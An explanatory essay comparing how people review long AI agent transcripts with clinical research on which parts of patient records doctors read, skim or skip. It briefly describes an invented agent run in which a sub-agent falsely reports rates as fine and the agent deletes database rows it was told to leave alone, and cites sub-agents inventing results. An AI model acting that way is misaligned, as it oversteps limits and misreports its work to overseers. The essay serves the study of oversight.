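# Where Human Attention Goes When People Review Long AI-Generated Records

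## What reviewers are given to read, and how long it would take

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People use agents to repair software, search the scientific literature, deal with customers and run experiments. The software around the agent keeps a full record of its work, called the transcript. A reviewer reads the transcript to decide whether the work was correct and acceptable. The reviewer might be an engineer about to put the agent's code into a product, an evaluator testing a new model, or an investigator called in after something broke. Transcripts can now be far too long for any of these people to read in full, so their judgment depends heavily on which parts they read.

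Doctors and nurses faced this problem earlier. American hospitals began moving patient records onto computers in the early 2000s, the records grew longer, and researchers began to measure which parts doctors and nurses open, look at and skip. Research on how people read agent transcripts is newer, and there is less of it. The clinical evidence can fill some of the gap, to the extent that the two kinds of record are alike.

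### What a transcript contains

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's log into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the available tools and any standing rules. In the loop, the model writes text, usually requests an action, receives the result and writes again. The loop can repeat from a handful of times to thousands. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grade.

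Suppose a retailer's dashboard shows too high a sales total for March. A manager tells an agent to find the cause and correct the script, but to leave the customer database alone. The agent begins with some reasoning text, in which it identifies duplicate orders as the likely cause. It then makes a tool call to list the files in a folder, and the tool output is four hundred file names. It opens the script, runs the tests (two pages of output with one warning in the middle), edits a line and runs the tests again.

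Some orders are in foreign currencies, so the agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent with its own log, to check the exchange rates. The sub-agent fills thirty pages. It cannot reach the source for two of the eleven currencies, so it uses February's rates for those two and reports to the main agent that the rates are fine. By now the main agent's context, the text it can work from at once, is nearly full. The software replaces the earlier part of the context with a one-page summary, a step called compaction. The summary covers the duplicates and the script but omits the instruction about the database. An hour later the agent deletes 212 duplicate rows from that database. Its final summary correctly states that it has removed the duplicates and that all tests pass.

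The manager may see even less, because many products show users a trace, a shortened version of the transcript that might reduce the sub-agent's thirty pages to a single line.

### The clinical counterpart

A clinical note has a more settled order. It usually opens with the history, which covers the patient's complaint and the course of the illness. The examination findings come next, followed by data that the software imports, such as laboratory results and medication lists. The note ends with the Assessment and Plan (some hospitals call it Impression and Plan), which gives the clinician's judgement and what the team will do about it. A patient's chart contains hundreds of these notes, along with nursing notes, telephone notes and discharge summaries.

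Clinical notes, like transcripts, are long and repetitive, and software fills in a good part of both. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* drew on a collection of 200,000 patient records to track templates and copied text, which are common in clinical notes. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021) observe in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* that hospital notes are criticized for their length and for content that writers carry over. Readers of both clinical notes and transcripts are short of time and accountable for the result.

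In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments that share a record system. In 2006 the median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. At an ordinary adult reading speed, the median 2022 chart would take about four hours to read. An emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes for each, including the interview, examination, tests and treatment.

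A reviewer who turns straight to an agent's final summary reads an account written by the system under review, whereas a doctor who turns straight to the Assessment and Plan reads the judgement of a colleague who saw the patient. The rest of the agent's transcript is in chronological order, so an important line can be anywhere in it.

### Reading time for one large run

Agent records can be much bigger than charts. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool, built largely at the UK AI Security Institute, for analysing long transcripts, and try it on a single run. The run comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked it to write its own paper. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens,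 the units of text a model reads and writes. The main agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents, received 57 messages from human operators and went through 8 compactions. Delegated work accounted for 89% of the tokens.

To turn tokens into hours one needs two conversion rates. OpenAI puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word. For reading speed, Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and arrived at 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction silently, with most people between 175 and 300. Then:

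13,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 9,750,000 words

9,750,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 40,966 minutes ≈ 683 hours

That is about 17 working weeks of 40 hours. The main agent's 11% is 1.07 million words, close to the length of all the *Harry Potter* books together, and would take about 75 hours to read. The run lasted six days, or 144 hours, so one person reading without sleep would take almost five times as long to read the record as the agents took to produce it. In one eight-hour day, a reviewer could read a little over 1% of it.

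Both conversion rates are rough, and the three-quarters rule may overestimate the word count here. Pilditch and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.7 as the model in this run (the original study names Opus 4.8), and Anthropic states that Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Whole run | Main agent only |
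|---|---|---|
| 0.75 words per token, 238 words a minute | 683 hours | 75 hours |
| Slower reader, 175 words a minute | 929 hours | 102 hours |
| Faster reader, 300 words a minute | 542 hours | 60 hours |
| 0.56 words per token, 238 words a minute | 506 hours | 56 hours |
| Skimming at 450 words a minute | 361 hours | 40 hours |

The skimming rate is an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver. Brysbaert reports it without endorsing Carver's theory of separate reading gears. Even at that rate, the main agent's part would take a working week to skim.

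Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose, and much of a transcript is code, file paths and error messages. Reviewers will read more slowly than 238 words a minute when they have to work out whether code is right, but can pass over a block of log lines they recognise in a second. Repetition also saves time. Pilditch and colleagues traced 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written earlier. Two thirds of these involved the manuscript folder, and a single draft section accounted for 102. Someone reading the complete record would probably see much of the same text repeatedly.

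In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four paid annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked the errors in 148 agent transcripts. The raw files averaged about 287,000 tokens for web research tasks and 617,000 for software repair. By the arithmetic above, files of those lengths would take 15 and 32 hours to read, but the annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes per transcript.

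Part of this gap arises because the raw files are full of identifiers, timestamps and settings that no one needs to read, and because a few very large files raise the average (the largest had about 7.5 million tokens). Even so, the annotators probably did not read everything else. They found 841 errors, between five and six per transcript, and Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators. That agreement is reassuring about the errors they marked, but it is much weaker evidence about errors in passages that all of them skipped.

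### Three purposes of review

Nobody needs all 683 hours, and how much a reviewer does need depends on the purpose of the review.

Someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work wants to know whether the result is right and good enough to use, so they start from the finished product and go into the transcript where a claim needs backing. In the research-agent study, Kirgis and colleagues had an author of the original human paper grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. It got 1 out of 6, a strong reject, for faults the grader could find in the paper itself: a sweeping negative conclusion drawn from a few failed experiments, and points buried in irrelevant detail.

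Someone evaluating a model, by contrast, wants to know how it tends to behave, so a run that ends well can be as informative as one that fails. The same research team also read the raw model calls and all the code, and found five instances in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft, so someone grading only the finished paper could not have known about them.

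Evaluators also need to count things across many runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* draws on 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts as long as a novel. One agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which a pass rate alone would have counted as failures to solve it. Such counts go wrong if the evaluator misses cases or sees cases that are not there, so the evaluator has to apply one definition consistently to every transcript.

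An evaluator may care about only a small part of the text. Pilditch and colleagues wanted to know how much of the big run went into thinking up solutions, and their labelling models put about 22,000 tokens in that category. A person could read that much in 70 minutes, given a reliable way to find it. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have missed some of this text because each output of the main agent received only one main label.

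Someone investigating an incident has to search for one event and then read outward from it. The log-analysis paper by Kirgis and colleagues uses the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm once found, so the search should tolerate false alarms in order to miss as few real cases as possible. The investigator then has to establish what the agent knew. In the invented run, this means going back to the manager's first instruction, and then to the compaction that dropped it.

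Missing the same passage can therefore be harmless in one review and serious in another. A false report that the main agent corrected makes no difference to the person accepting the paper, but it is a finding for the evaluator. Any figure for how much reviewers miss should be reported with the purpose of the review.

### Three kinds of miss

It also matters why a reviewer missed something. Suppose that the manager in the invented run never learns about February's exchange rates. The words may never have been displayed, either because the trace reduced the sub-agent's log to one line or because the manager didn't open a link to the full log. Sometimes nobody outside the company that runs the model can see the words. OpenAI explains that reasoning models produce internal text that does not appear in the answer. Software that labels transcripts for human readers may also work from incomplete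 text. By default, Transect's built-in phase labelling uses excerpts of at most 300 characters of a message or reasoning passage, so a model can label a stretch of work without having received the sentence that mattered.

Or the manager may have opened the sub-agent's log, scrolled through thirty pages of output, and gone past the line about the two missing currencies without looking at it. An access log, which records who opened which document and when, would count that log as opened. Only an eye tracker, or something similar, could show that the manager did not look at the line.

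Lastly, the manager may have read the words but not understood them, or not seen why they mattered. Pilditch and colleagues describe a human attention bottleneck in which reviewing takes scarce expertise as well as time, because the reader has to connect events that are far apart in the record. In the case of the deleted rows, a reviewer might read the instruction on page one, the compaction summary on page sixty and the deletion on page ninety, and fail to connect them. Only questioning the reviewer would reveal this failure, because the eye-tracking data would look normal. Displaying the deletion more prominently would not necessarily help this reviewer, who had already read it.

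## Which parts of a patient's record clinicians read

Much of the research on how clinicians read concerns the progress note, in which a doctor records a patient's current state and the plan for their care. Some researchers have used eye trackers to follow readers through a single note. Others have used access logs to see which of a patient's notes anyone opened. Eye tracking measures reading more directly, but logs cover far more patients.

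### Inside a single note

*What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?* (Brown, Marquard and colleagues, 2014) used an eye tracker to record where ten hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital patients) looked as they read three electronic notes. The doctors also gave a simulated verbal handoff for each note, as if briefing a colleague who was taking over the patient. The researchers then interviewed the doctors about their reading.

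The recordings showed how long doctors spent on each section and how fast they read it. Speed matters because longer sections take more time even when read with the same care. The doctors spent the most time on Impression and Plan, and they read it very slowly. They read the medication profile, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, and gave these sections less attention even when they held more content than Impression and Plan.

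Similarly, only 9% of the information in the doctors' handoffs was missing from Impression and Plan. The doctors may still have taken in more than that from the other sections, because a note's writer normally repeats the important findings when explaining the plan. If the plan mentions a low potassium level and the reader includes it in the handoff, it counts as information found in Impression and Plan, even if the reader first saw it in the laboratory table.

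The task also affects what doctors read. In a handoff, the next doctor needs to learn what is wrong and what to do about it, which is roughly what Impression and Plan covers. A doctor checking a drug dose would presumably have looked elsewhere. Doctors can also read a table quickly without being careless, since they can see that a column of blood results is normal much faster than they can follow a paragraph of reasoning. Brown and colleagues nevertheless concluded that readers largely ignore the data that software imports into notes, and suggested rethinking how much of it notes should include.

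That evidence comes from only ten doctors and three notes, but other methods also suggest that readers value similar parts of a note, though the order in which they read varies more. In *A comparative observational study of inpatient clinical note-entry and reading/retrieval styles*, researchers watched physicians use two hospital record systems. The physicians turned first to the Assessment and Plan in a progress note, but to the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming) in an admission note. After that, the order varied a good deal, apparently to suit how each physician worked.

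Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, gave a different account in *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019). Of the 22 who described how they read a single note, 14 said they began with the patient's history, at the top of the note, and only six with the Assessment and Plan, which is usually at the bottom. Yet when the residents listed the information they valued most, the latest Assessment and Plan was near the top, with the chief complaint and past medical history. Laboratory results, imaging and medications often made the top five but ranked lower.

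Clinicians also spend time scrolling to the parts they read. The same residents reviewed four patient cases of nine notes each while software recorded their screens. They scrolled for an average of 4.2 minutes per case, about 39% of their reading time. They spent roughly 72 seconds on each note, including 28 seconds of scrolling. People can read some text as it moves, so not all of the scrolling time was wasted. Still, every resident who answered the question called the amount of information in notes a barrier to reading them.

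Clinicians pay almost no attention to some sections. Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic progress notes must be 're-engineered' to be more useful* describes University of Missouri research in which 16 primary care physicians read earlier progress notes to prepare for appointments. They ignored parts of the notes, including the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body. The researchers explained that billing, compliance and fear of malpractice claims had shaped the notes more than the needs of the next reader had.

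How much of a note a selective reader misses depends on how its words are divided among sections. In the Seattle hospitals that Payne and colleagues studied, the average progress note ran to 886 words, about 500 of them in the Assessment and Plan. The sections that software fills most heavily (allergies, medications and laboratory results) made up only 22% of the note. A doctor who read only the Assessment and Plan would therefore read more than half of the average note, although some of that text would be carried over from previous days.

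### What skimming does to the noticing of errors

Skimming a section is most likely to matter when it contains an error. Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, ran three eye-tracking experiments with fourth-year medical students. In each, every student read some texts carefully and skimmed others for the gist.

In the first, 28 students read short descriptions of patients. They read at an average of 202 words a minute and skimmed at 471, close to Carver's older estimate of 450. When they skimmed, their eyes paused 38 times per description instead of 83, and moved backwards 11 times instead of 27. The backward movements matter because readers often make them when a sentence does not fit with what came before or with what they know.

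The third experiment tested this directly. Twenty students read 56 single sentences about medicine, some true and some false. For example, one true sentence was that type 2 diabetes can damage the eyes, nerves and kidneys, and its false counterpart was that diabetes can cause "panda eyes" (bruising around the eyes). The researchers separated the first pass through each sentence from any re-reading.

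| Average re-reading time per sentence | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading carefully | 1.70 seconds | 2.11 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Skimming | 0.45 seconds | 0.53 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

Whether the sentence was true made no reliable difference on the first pass. Careful readers then spent 24% longer going back over false sentences than true ones, which suggests that they had noticed a problem. Skimmers hardly went back at all. They gave false sentences about 16% more time, but this was little time in absolute terms and within the range of chance. They may still have noticed something, and Soltan and colleagues accept that a larger experiment might find a small but real effect.

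A bigger problem with applying these results to catching errors in practice is that nobody asked the students to look for mistakes, and the questions they answered afterwards did not depend on whether the sentences were true. Someone actively checking a record might do better. The researchers also inferred noticing from eye movements and did not measure comprehension, so a skimmer might have seen that a sentence was absurd and moved on.

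On the other hand, each false sentence conflicted with general medical knowledge, so a reader could reject it without checking anything else. Errors in real records are often plausible but false for the particular patient, such as the wrong dose or the wrong leg. To catch one, the reader has to compare two passages, or compare a passage with the patient. If skimmers are slow to react to a sentence that contradicts what they already know, they will probably do worse with one that contradicts something on another page.

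Knowing the conclusion makes the evidence quicker to take in, which helps explain why readers like to see it early. In the second experiment, 28 students read lists of symptoms, each after a line that either gave the diagnosis or had it blanked out. Knowing the diagnosis cut the average re-reading time from 1.97 to 1.46 seconds in careful reading, and from 0.47 to 0.31 seconds in skimming. The experiment did not test wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether one would have made readers hurry past the symptoms that contradicted it.

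### Readers who start from the conclusion

Radiology reports offer a simple example of this habit, because they normally have a findings section that describes the scan and a conclusion that interprets it. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (2026), Kassab, Bailly and colleagues asked physicians in France how they read reports on CT and MRI scans. Of the 1,253 who replied, 17.4% said they read only the conclusion, 9.9% said they looked at the images without reading the report, and 12.5% said they varied their approach.

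The researchers describe the remaining 60.3% as reading the whole report, but only 28.5% of the physicians said they read all of it. The other 31.8% said that whether they read the findings depends on the conclusion, so they may stop if the conclusion sounds routine. The ratings of individual sections are consistent with this, as 81% of respondents always read the conclusion and 37.5% always read the findings.

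These answers are self-reported, so physicians may be describing the reading they think they ought to do, and the true share who stop at the conclusion could be higher. The sample is also skewed. The researchers sent the questionnaire to about 17,000 people, most of them members of a Facebook group for French residents, and 7.4% answered. Seven in ten respondents were under 35. Doctors interested enough in radiology reports to answer 20 questions about them may well read them more thoroughly than their colleagues.

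The conclusion also reaches people who never open the report, because 55.7% of respondents copy it word for word into their own notes and another 39.5% reword or shorten it. Those notes can omit a qualification that appears only in the findings, even if the physician who wrote them had read it.

### Choosing among the notes

Much of a patient's record goes unread because clinicians don't open the notes. Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues (2011), in *Use of electronic clinical documentation*, used access logs from a large urban hospital to measure how long staff spent writing and viewing notes. Staff spent between 7 and 56 minutes a day viewing notes, depending on their role, and 16% of notes were never read by anyone. Whether colleagues read a note depended strongly on the writer's role: 38% of nurses' notes went unread by other users, compared with 16% of notes by attendings (the senior doctors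 in charge) and 8% by residents.

Viewing also fell quickly as notes got older, although staff still opened a few after two years. This pattern is hard to judge because an old note is usually less relevant than a new one but is occasionally the only place where someone explained an allergy or an abandoned treatment.

In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) studied 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic in Oregon, one per patient. They counted the earlier notes that anyone opened from three days before the visit until three days after the clinic closed the visit's record. Earlier notes ought to be useful at such a clinic because patients often have the same few problems for years, and the previous visit is an obvious place to start.

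| | Ophthalmologists | Clinic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Notes opened per visit (median) | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the available notes opened (mean) | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Visits in which they opened no earlier eye-clinic visit note | 51.6% | 30.5% |
| Visits in which they opened the most recent eye-clinic visit note | 29.9% | 41.4% |

The staff here are mainly technicians, who usually look through the chart and start the new note before the doctor edits it. They opened more of the chart than the doctors did, but neither group opened much. Ophthalmologists opened at least one earlier visit note in 48.4% of visits but the latest one in only 29.9%. Unless the two figures count visits differently, they opened an older note without opening the latest in at least 18.5% of visits. This seems inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' statement that both groups looked almost exclusively at the latest visit note.

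Primary care physicians are also selective about reading eye clinic notes. In *Understanding Primary Care Physicians’ Comprehension of Eye Care Notes*, 29% of 82 physicians said they always read their patients' eye care notes, and 65% said they sometimes did. These figures are also self-reported, with no log to compare them against.

Timing also affects how many people read a note. Payne and colleagues counted views of 250 hospital progress notes within 12 hours of signing, excluding views by doctors on the patient's own team. The notes had 4,036 views, about 16 each. Notes signed before noon had the most readers, followed by those signed in the afternoon and then those signed between 4 and 8 pm. Yet 29% of all notes were signed after 4 pm.

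The effect came from doctors and other providers. Nurses read late notes as much as early ones, probably because nurses work through the night and most doctors do not. The 12-hour limit must account for some of the difference, since it excludes a doctor's reading of a 6 pm note at 8 the next morning. By then, though, the note describes the patient's condition and plan from the day before.

Interviews at the same hospitals suggest that professions also differ in what they want from a note. Nurses and therapists preferred detail, wanted to know more about where the patient would go after discharge, and would have been happy to drop the laboratory and radiology sections. Senior doctors who set documentation policy wanted to keep the medication list. Residents wrote notes partly to remind themselves what they still had to do. A section that most people skip may therefore have a small group of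 readers who depend on it.

Clinicians do not seem to read proportionally more when a record is very long. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, gave 29 physicians the records of three patients with complicated histories and asked them to summarise each patient's situation and write a plan, with no time limit on any one case. The physicians worked in a test system with prepared summaries and timelines alongside the original notes.

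| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of clinical notes | 997 | 1,863 | 3,050 |
| Average review time | 34 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average number of notes opened | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

On average, the physicians opened 8.3 notes per review, though some opened none, and followed 2.9 links from a summary to the note behind it. They opened fewer notes and spent less time on the record with three times as many pages. The record's length may not be the cause, because every physician reviewed the patients in the same order and may have spent the first case learning the system or been tired by the third. Still, the result suggests that how much people read depends more on their time and energy, and on the summaries available, than on the length of the record.

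The layout probably also influenced which pages the physicians chose. The system opened on an overview page, and in 71% of reviews the physician went next to a page about the patient's circumstances and wishes. The pages they chose first mostly followed the order of the menu. But the instructions had asked for the kind of information on those pages, so one cannot separate the effect of the menu from that of the task.

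### What eye trackers and access logs can show

An access log might show that a doctor opened a note at 9:02 and something else at 9:09, but not whether the doctor saw the dangerously low potassium level in the note's laboratory table. The doctor may have read the note for seven minutes, or glanced at it and then taken a phone call, so researchers who use logs to measure time have to choose how long a gap to count as work. In *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, the estimates held up when the researchers varied this cut-off between five and ten minutes, which is reassuring for estimates of the total time that doctors spend in the record.

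Emén and colleagues counted a note as opened only if it stayed on screen for at least five seconds. At the careful reading speed in the experiment with medical students, a person can read about 17 words in that time. The low figures from the eye clinic therefore, if anything, overstate how many notes the doctors read.

Logs can also miss reading that did happen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their logs may not fully capture what people saw in summary views, and that they left out separate imaging systems. A template can pull earlier data into today's note, where the doctor reads it without opening the old one, or a colleague can mention it in conversation.

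An eye tracker would show whether the doctor's eyes stopped on the fourth row. It records where each pause falls and how long it lasts, about a fifth of a second in careful reading, but not why the doctor paused. A long pause can come from interest, confusion or a wandering mind, and a short one may be all an experienced doctor needs to recognise a normal value.

The handoff adds evidence of what the doctor retained. A doctor who mentions the potassium must have learned it from somewhere, but one who leaves it out may have overlooked it, forgotten it, or decided that the next doctor did not need to know. Doctors may also leave out a normal result that they checked carefully. It was therefore useful for Brown and colleagues to collect gaze, handoffs and interviews from the same readers, as each provides some information that the others don't.

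Eye trackers and logs are much better at establishing that someone did not read a passage than that someone did. If no one opened a note in the record system, no one read it there. If a reader's eyes never came near thirty lines of a table, the reader did not study those lines. Certainty about what people did not read is also more useful for predicting which parts of a long record will go unread.

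Eye-tracking experiments record reading in more detail than logs do, but on a smaller scale. The experiments involved between 10 and 28 people, who knew they were being recorded and may have read more conscientiously than usual. The eye-clinic logs cover nearly ten thousand ordinary visits, with no experimenter in the room. Both kinds of study find that reading is concentrated on certain parts of the record, which is encouraging, but they measure different choices. The logs show whether a doctor opened a note at all, while eye tracking shows how a doctor moves through one already on the screen.

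### The case for selective reading

Much of what clinicians skip in a note is available somewhere better, so it would be unfair to read these figures as a list of failings. The residents in *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* complained about data that software had filled in automatically, and many said they could find it more easily, and in a more readable form, elsewhere in the record. They were probably right to look there, because the laboratory screen may already have this morning's results, which yesterday's note lacks. A study that tracks a doctor's eyes only within the note would record the laboratory table as neglected even if the doctor was reading newer results on the laboratory screen.

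Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about whole notes. They point to how the software works and state that their findings do not imply inadequate review or poor care. In their example, the list displays visit notes as prominently as telephone and imaging notes, so finding the right one takes time. Doctors respond by using templates that gather the important data for them.

Doctors can also rely on other people to read the record. Staff opened at least one earlier eye-clinic visit note in 69.5% of visits. Of all the notes that the researchers counted as opened, 38.9% were opened only by staff and 20.1% only by the ophthalmologist.

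This is a good defence, but some risk remains because the doctor also relies on the technician's judgement about what to pass on. Chen and colleagues say that these choices probably influence the doctor's decisions. Prepared summaries carry the same risk. Emén and colleagues cite a test in which physicians answered 70% of clinical questions from summaries alone, although they had the original notes. This saves a great deal of time when the summary is right, but a physician who opens eight notes from a record of three thousand pages will find an omission only by luck.

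The argument that skipped data are available elsewhere also depends on the reader looking there. A doctor who skips the laboratory table because there is a separate laboratory screen, but then doesn't open that screen, misses the result. None of these studies followed individual results through every screen to see how often that happens.

None of these studies linked a skipped section to a missed finding and then to harm. Chen and colleagues had no data on how the patients fared, so their statement that the care was not necessarily inadequate is a fair caution, not a result. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the French survey, in which about 7% of physicians admitted to having made a medical error because they had not read a radiology report carefully enough. This figure is a share of physicians, not an error rate per report, and it is probably too low because people are reluctant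 to admit mistakes even anonymously.

In the same survey by Kassab and colleagues, 53.6% of the physicians said they had not made such an error, and 38.8% were unsure. Being unsure is reasonable, because a doctor who never read a line in a report will usually learn that it mattered only if something goes wrong and someone traces the cause back to the report.

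## How copied text hides what is new

A doctor can go straight to the Assessment and Plan in the latest note and still miss the one thing that changed overnight, because most of the text around it may be copied from the previous day's note. Clinicians call this copy-forward. Copying, templates and imported data all lengthen notes, often without adding anything new, which is known as note bloat.

### How a note grows

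In the Seattle hospitals that Payne and colleagues studied, nearly every progress note started from a template, a prepared outline that the software partly fills in. Doctors also commonly copied the previous day's Assessment and Plan into the new note and added the day's assessment, so that section grew with each day in hospital and passed 2,000 words in some notes. They often copied the history and examination findings too, but did not keep adding to them, so those sections stayed short.

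Templates can also add false statements about the patient to a note. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* gives the example of default examination findings that nobody observed.

The mix of typed, copied and templated text differs between clinics and hospitals. In the outpatient notes from 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the text and copied 14.7%, and the other 55.9% came from templates. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes, whose writers typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, with 36% from templates. Hospital doctors probably copy more because they write about the same patient every day, and yesterday's note is still mostly right.

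According to *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, copied text made up half of all characters in residents' notes. When residents had more notes to write in a day, they typed less and relied more on copying and templates.

### How much of the text is repeated

The largest count of duplicated text is in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). It covers all 104 million notes that Penn Medicine staff wrote from 2015 to 2020, which contain nearly 33 billion words about almost two million patients. Of those words, 50.1% repeated earlier text about the same patient.

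Their software moved a ten-word window through each note, one word at a time. If the same sequence appeared in an earlier note on that patient, or earlier in the same note, all ten words counted as duplicates. If a doctor copies a 40-word paragraph and changes "left" to "right" in the middle, no window containing "right" will match, but every other word also falls in a window that does. The software therefore counts 39 duplicates and one new word.

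Ten words in a row rarely match by chance, so most of what this method finds is real repetition. Because it misses paraphrases, the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

About half of the repeated text (54.1%) came from the same author and the rest from someone else. This split is rough because the researchers treated the most recent note with the same words as the source. If a resident copied a surgeon's sentence and the surgeon repeated it in the next note, it would count as the resident's. Shared templates can also look like copying between colleagues.

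The share of text that was repeated rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of this rise may come from the method. The collection begins in January 2015, so the software had few earlier notes to match against the first year's text.

Other researchers compared notes over a shorter distance, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

| | Notes compared | Compared with | Repeated text |
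|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkamp and colleagues | 104 million, of all types | Any earlier note on the patient | 50.1% of all words |
| *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* | 1.05 million outpatient notes | The same author's last note on the patient | Median 58.8% in 2018 |
| Payne and colleagues | Daily notes from 1,000 hospital admissions | The previous day's note | Median 66% |

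The outpatient research gives better evidence of a trend, because it always compared a note with the one before it. From 2009 to 2018, the median note grew by 60%, from 401 to 642 words, and median redundancy rose by 11 percentage points, from 47.9%. Multiplying these medians suggests that a typical note went from roughly 192 repeated words and 209 new ones to 378 repeated and 264 new, so repetition made up over three quarters of the growth.

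### What repetition does to readers

Copied text could make an outdated statement look current, make new facts harder to notice, or make an error look confirmed. The most direct evidence is about outdated statements.

Payne and colleagues highlighted the text that each note shared with the previous day's, and physicians rated its risk on a six-point scale. They found minimal or some risk from human copying in 23 of 88 pairs of notes, compared with 5 of 29 pairs in a second set of reviews.

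In one example rated as minimal risk, a note said that surgeons would operate "today" when they had operated the day before. In an example rated as some risk, the plan still included "will obtain MRI" although the scan results appeared elsewhere in the same note. A reader who goes straight to the plan could easily conclude that the scan was still to come. The rating also reflected the writer's copying of the entire history, which carries a legal risk of fraud.

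No pair in the sample carried a major risk, but 88 pairs are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If 3% of all pairs contained one, a random sample of 88 would still include none about 7% of the time. The physicians judged only the text and did not check whether anyone had acted on it.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* links copying more specifically to outdated statements. Of the error types studied, only timing errors were significantly associated with the proportion of copied text in a note. Omissions were the most common error within copied text, at 61%, but were not significantly associated with that proportion.

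Dilution is harder to establish. The amount of repeated text is well measured, and it's reasonable to infer that a reader who skims 378 old words will miss some of the 264 new ones. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review, asserts that note bloat buries key diagnostic information but doesn't measure the effect. A direct test would give two groups of readers the same new facts, one group with the repeated text and one without, and count how many facts each group noticed.

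Cahoon and colleagues built something similar for AI readers, software that removes templated text from patients' charts and keeps only the first instance of each copied passage. For 1,000 Stanford patients, it cut the text by 47.3%, or about 220,000 tokens per patient on average. The researchers then had language models extract facts from original and shortened charts of transplant and obstetric patients. Average accuracy barely changed, with differences ranging from a loss of 0.009 to a gain of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

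Removing the text therefore neither helped nor hurt the models' performance much. Repetition may well be a bigger problem for people, because a doctor with 20 minutes has to choose what to skip, whereas a model processes all the text it receives.

The claim that copying spreads errors is well supported, but the idea that repetition makes an error look confirmed is mostly inferred. One doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* complained that because of copying and pasting "often wrong information is perpetuated". Steinkamp and colleagues describe "viral copies of errata" that become impossible to correct because there are too many copies and no way to mark them as wrong.

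Since nearly half of duplicated text apparently comes from another author, a reader may find the same mistake under three different names. The reader could easily take this as agreement between three clinicians, although two of them may only have copied the third. None of this research tested whether this repetition makes readers more confident.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested a related effect on AI readers. They added an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to a patient's notes and asked a language model to summarise the hospital stay. The main model they tested repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not.

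The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. So the error spread without being stated more confidently, at least after one step. A clinician on the team checked 24 cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

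### Why clinicians copy anyway

Copying is so common that Steinkamp and colleagues do not blame individual clinicians for it. They call it adaptive, a rational response to record systems that require a separate document for every visit and every author. Some facts, such as the reason a treatment failed, stay true and important for years. Few clinicians have time to search old notes, so copying such a fact into the latest note is the main way to keep it visible.

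Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a simple ban on copying would also cause problems, because it would scatter information across more notes. The average telephone note at Penn contained only 42 new words, so a reader would have to open about 12 of them to find 500 new words, while a hospital admission note had 798. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest a single shared document that clinicians update, with a history of every change.

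Hospital leaders in Seattle likewise valued the collective memory in progress notes because it saved staff from "reinventing the wheel". The hospital doctors disagreed sharply about this. Some wanted a short note about the day's changes and thought the story of the whole stay belonged in a separate summary.

Copying also saves time. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, an administrator described copying a patient's previous medications into a request for the physician to prescribe, rather than working out the list from scratch. This shortcut is sensible as long as the old list is still right, and most copying is safe under the same condition.

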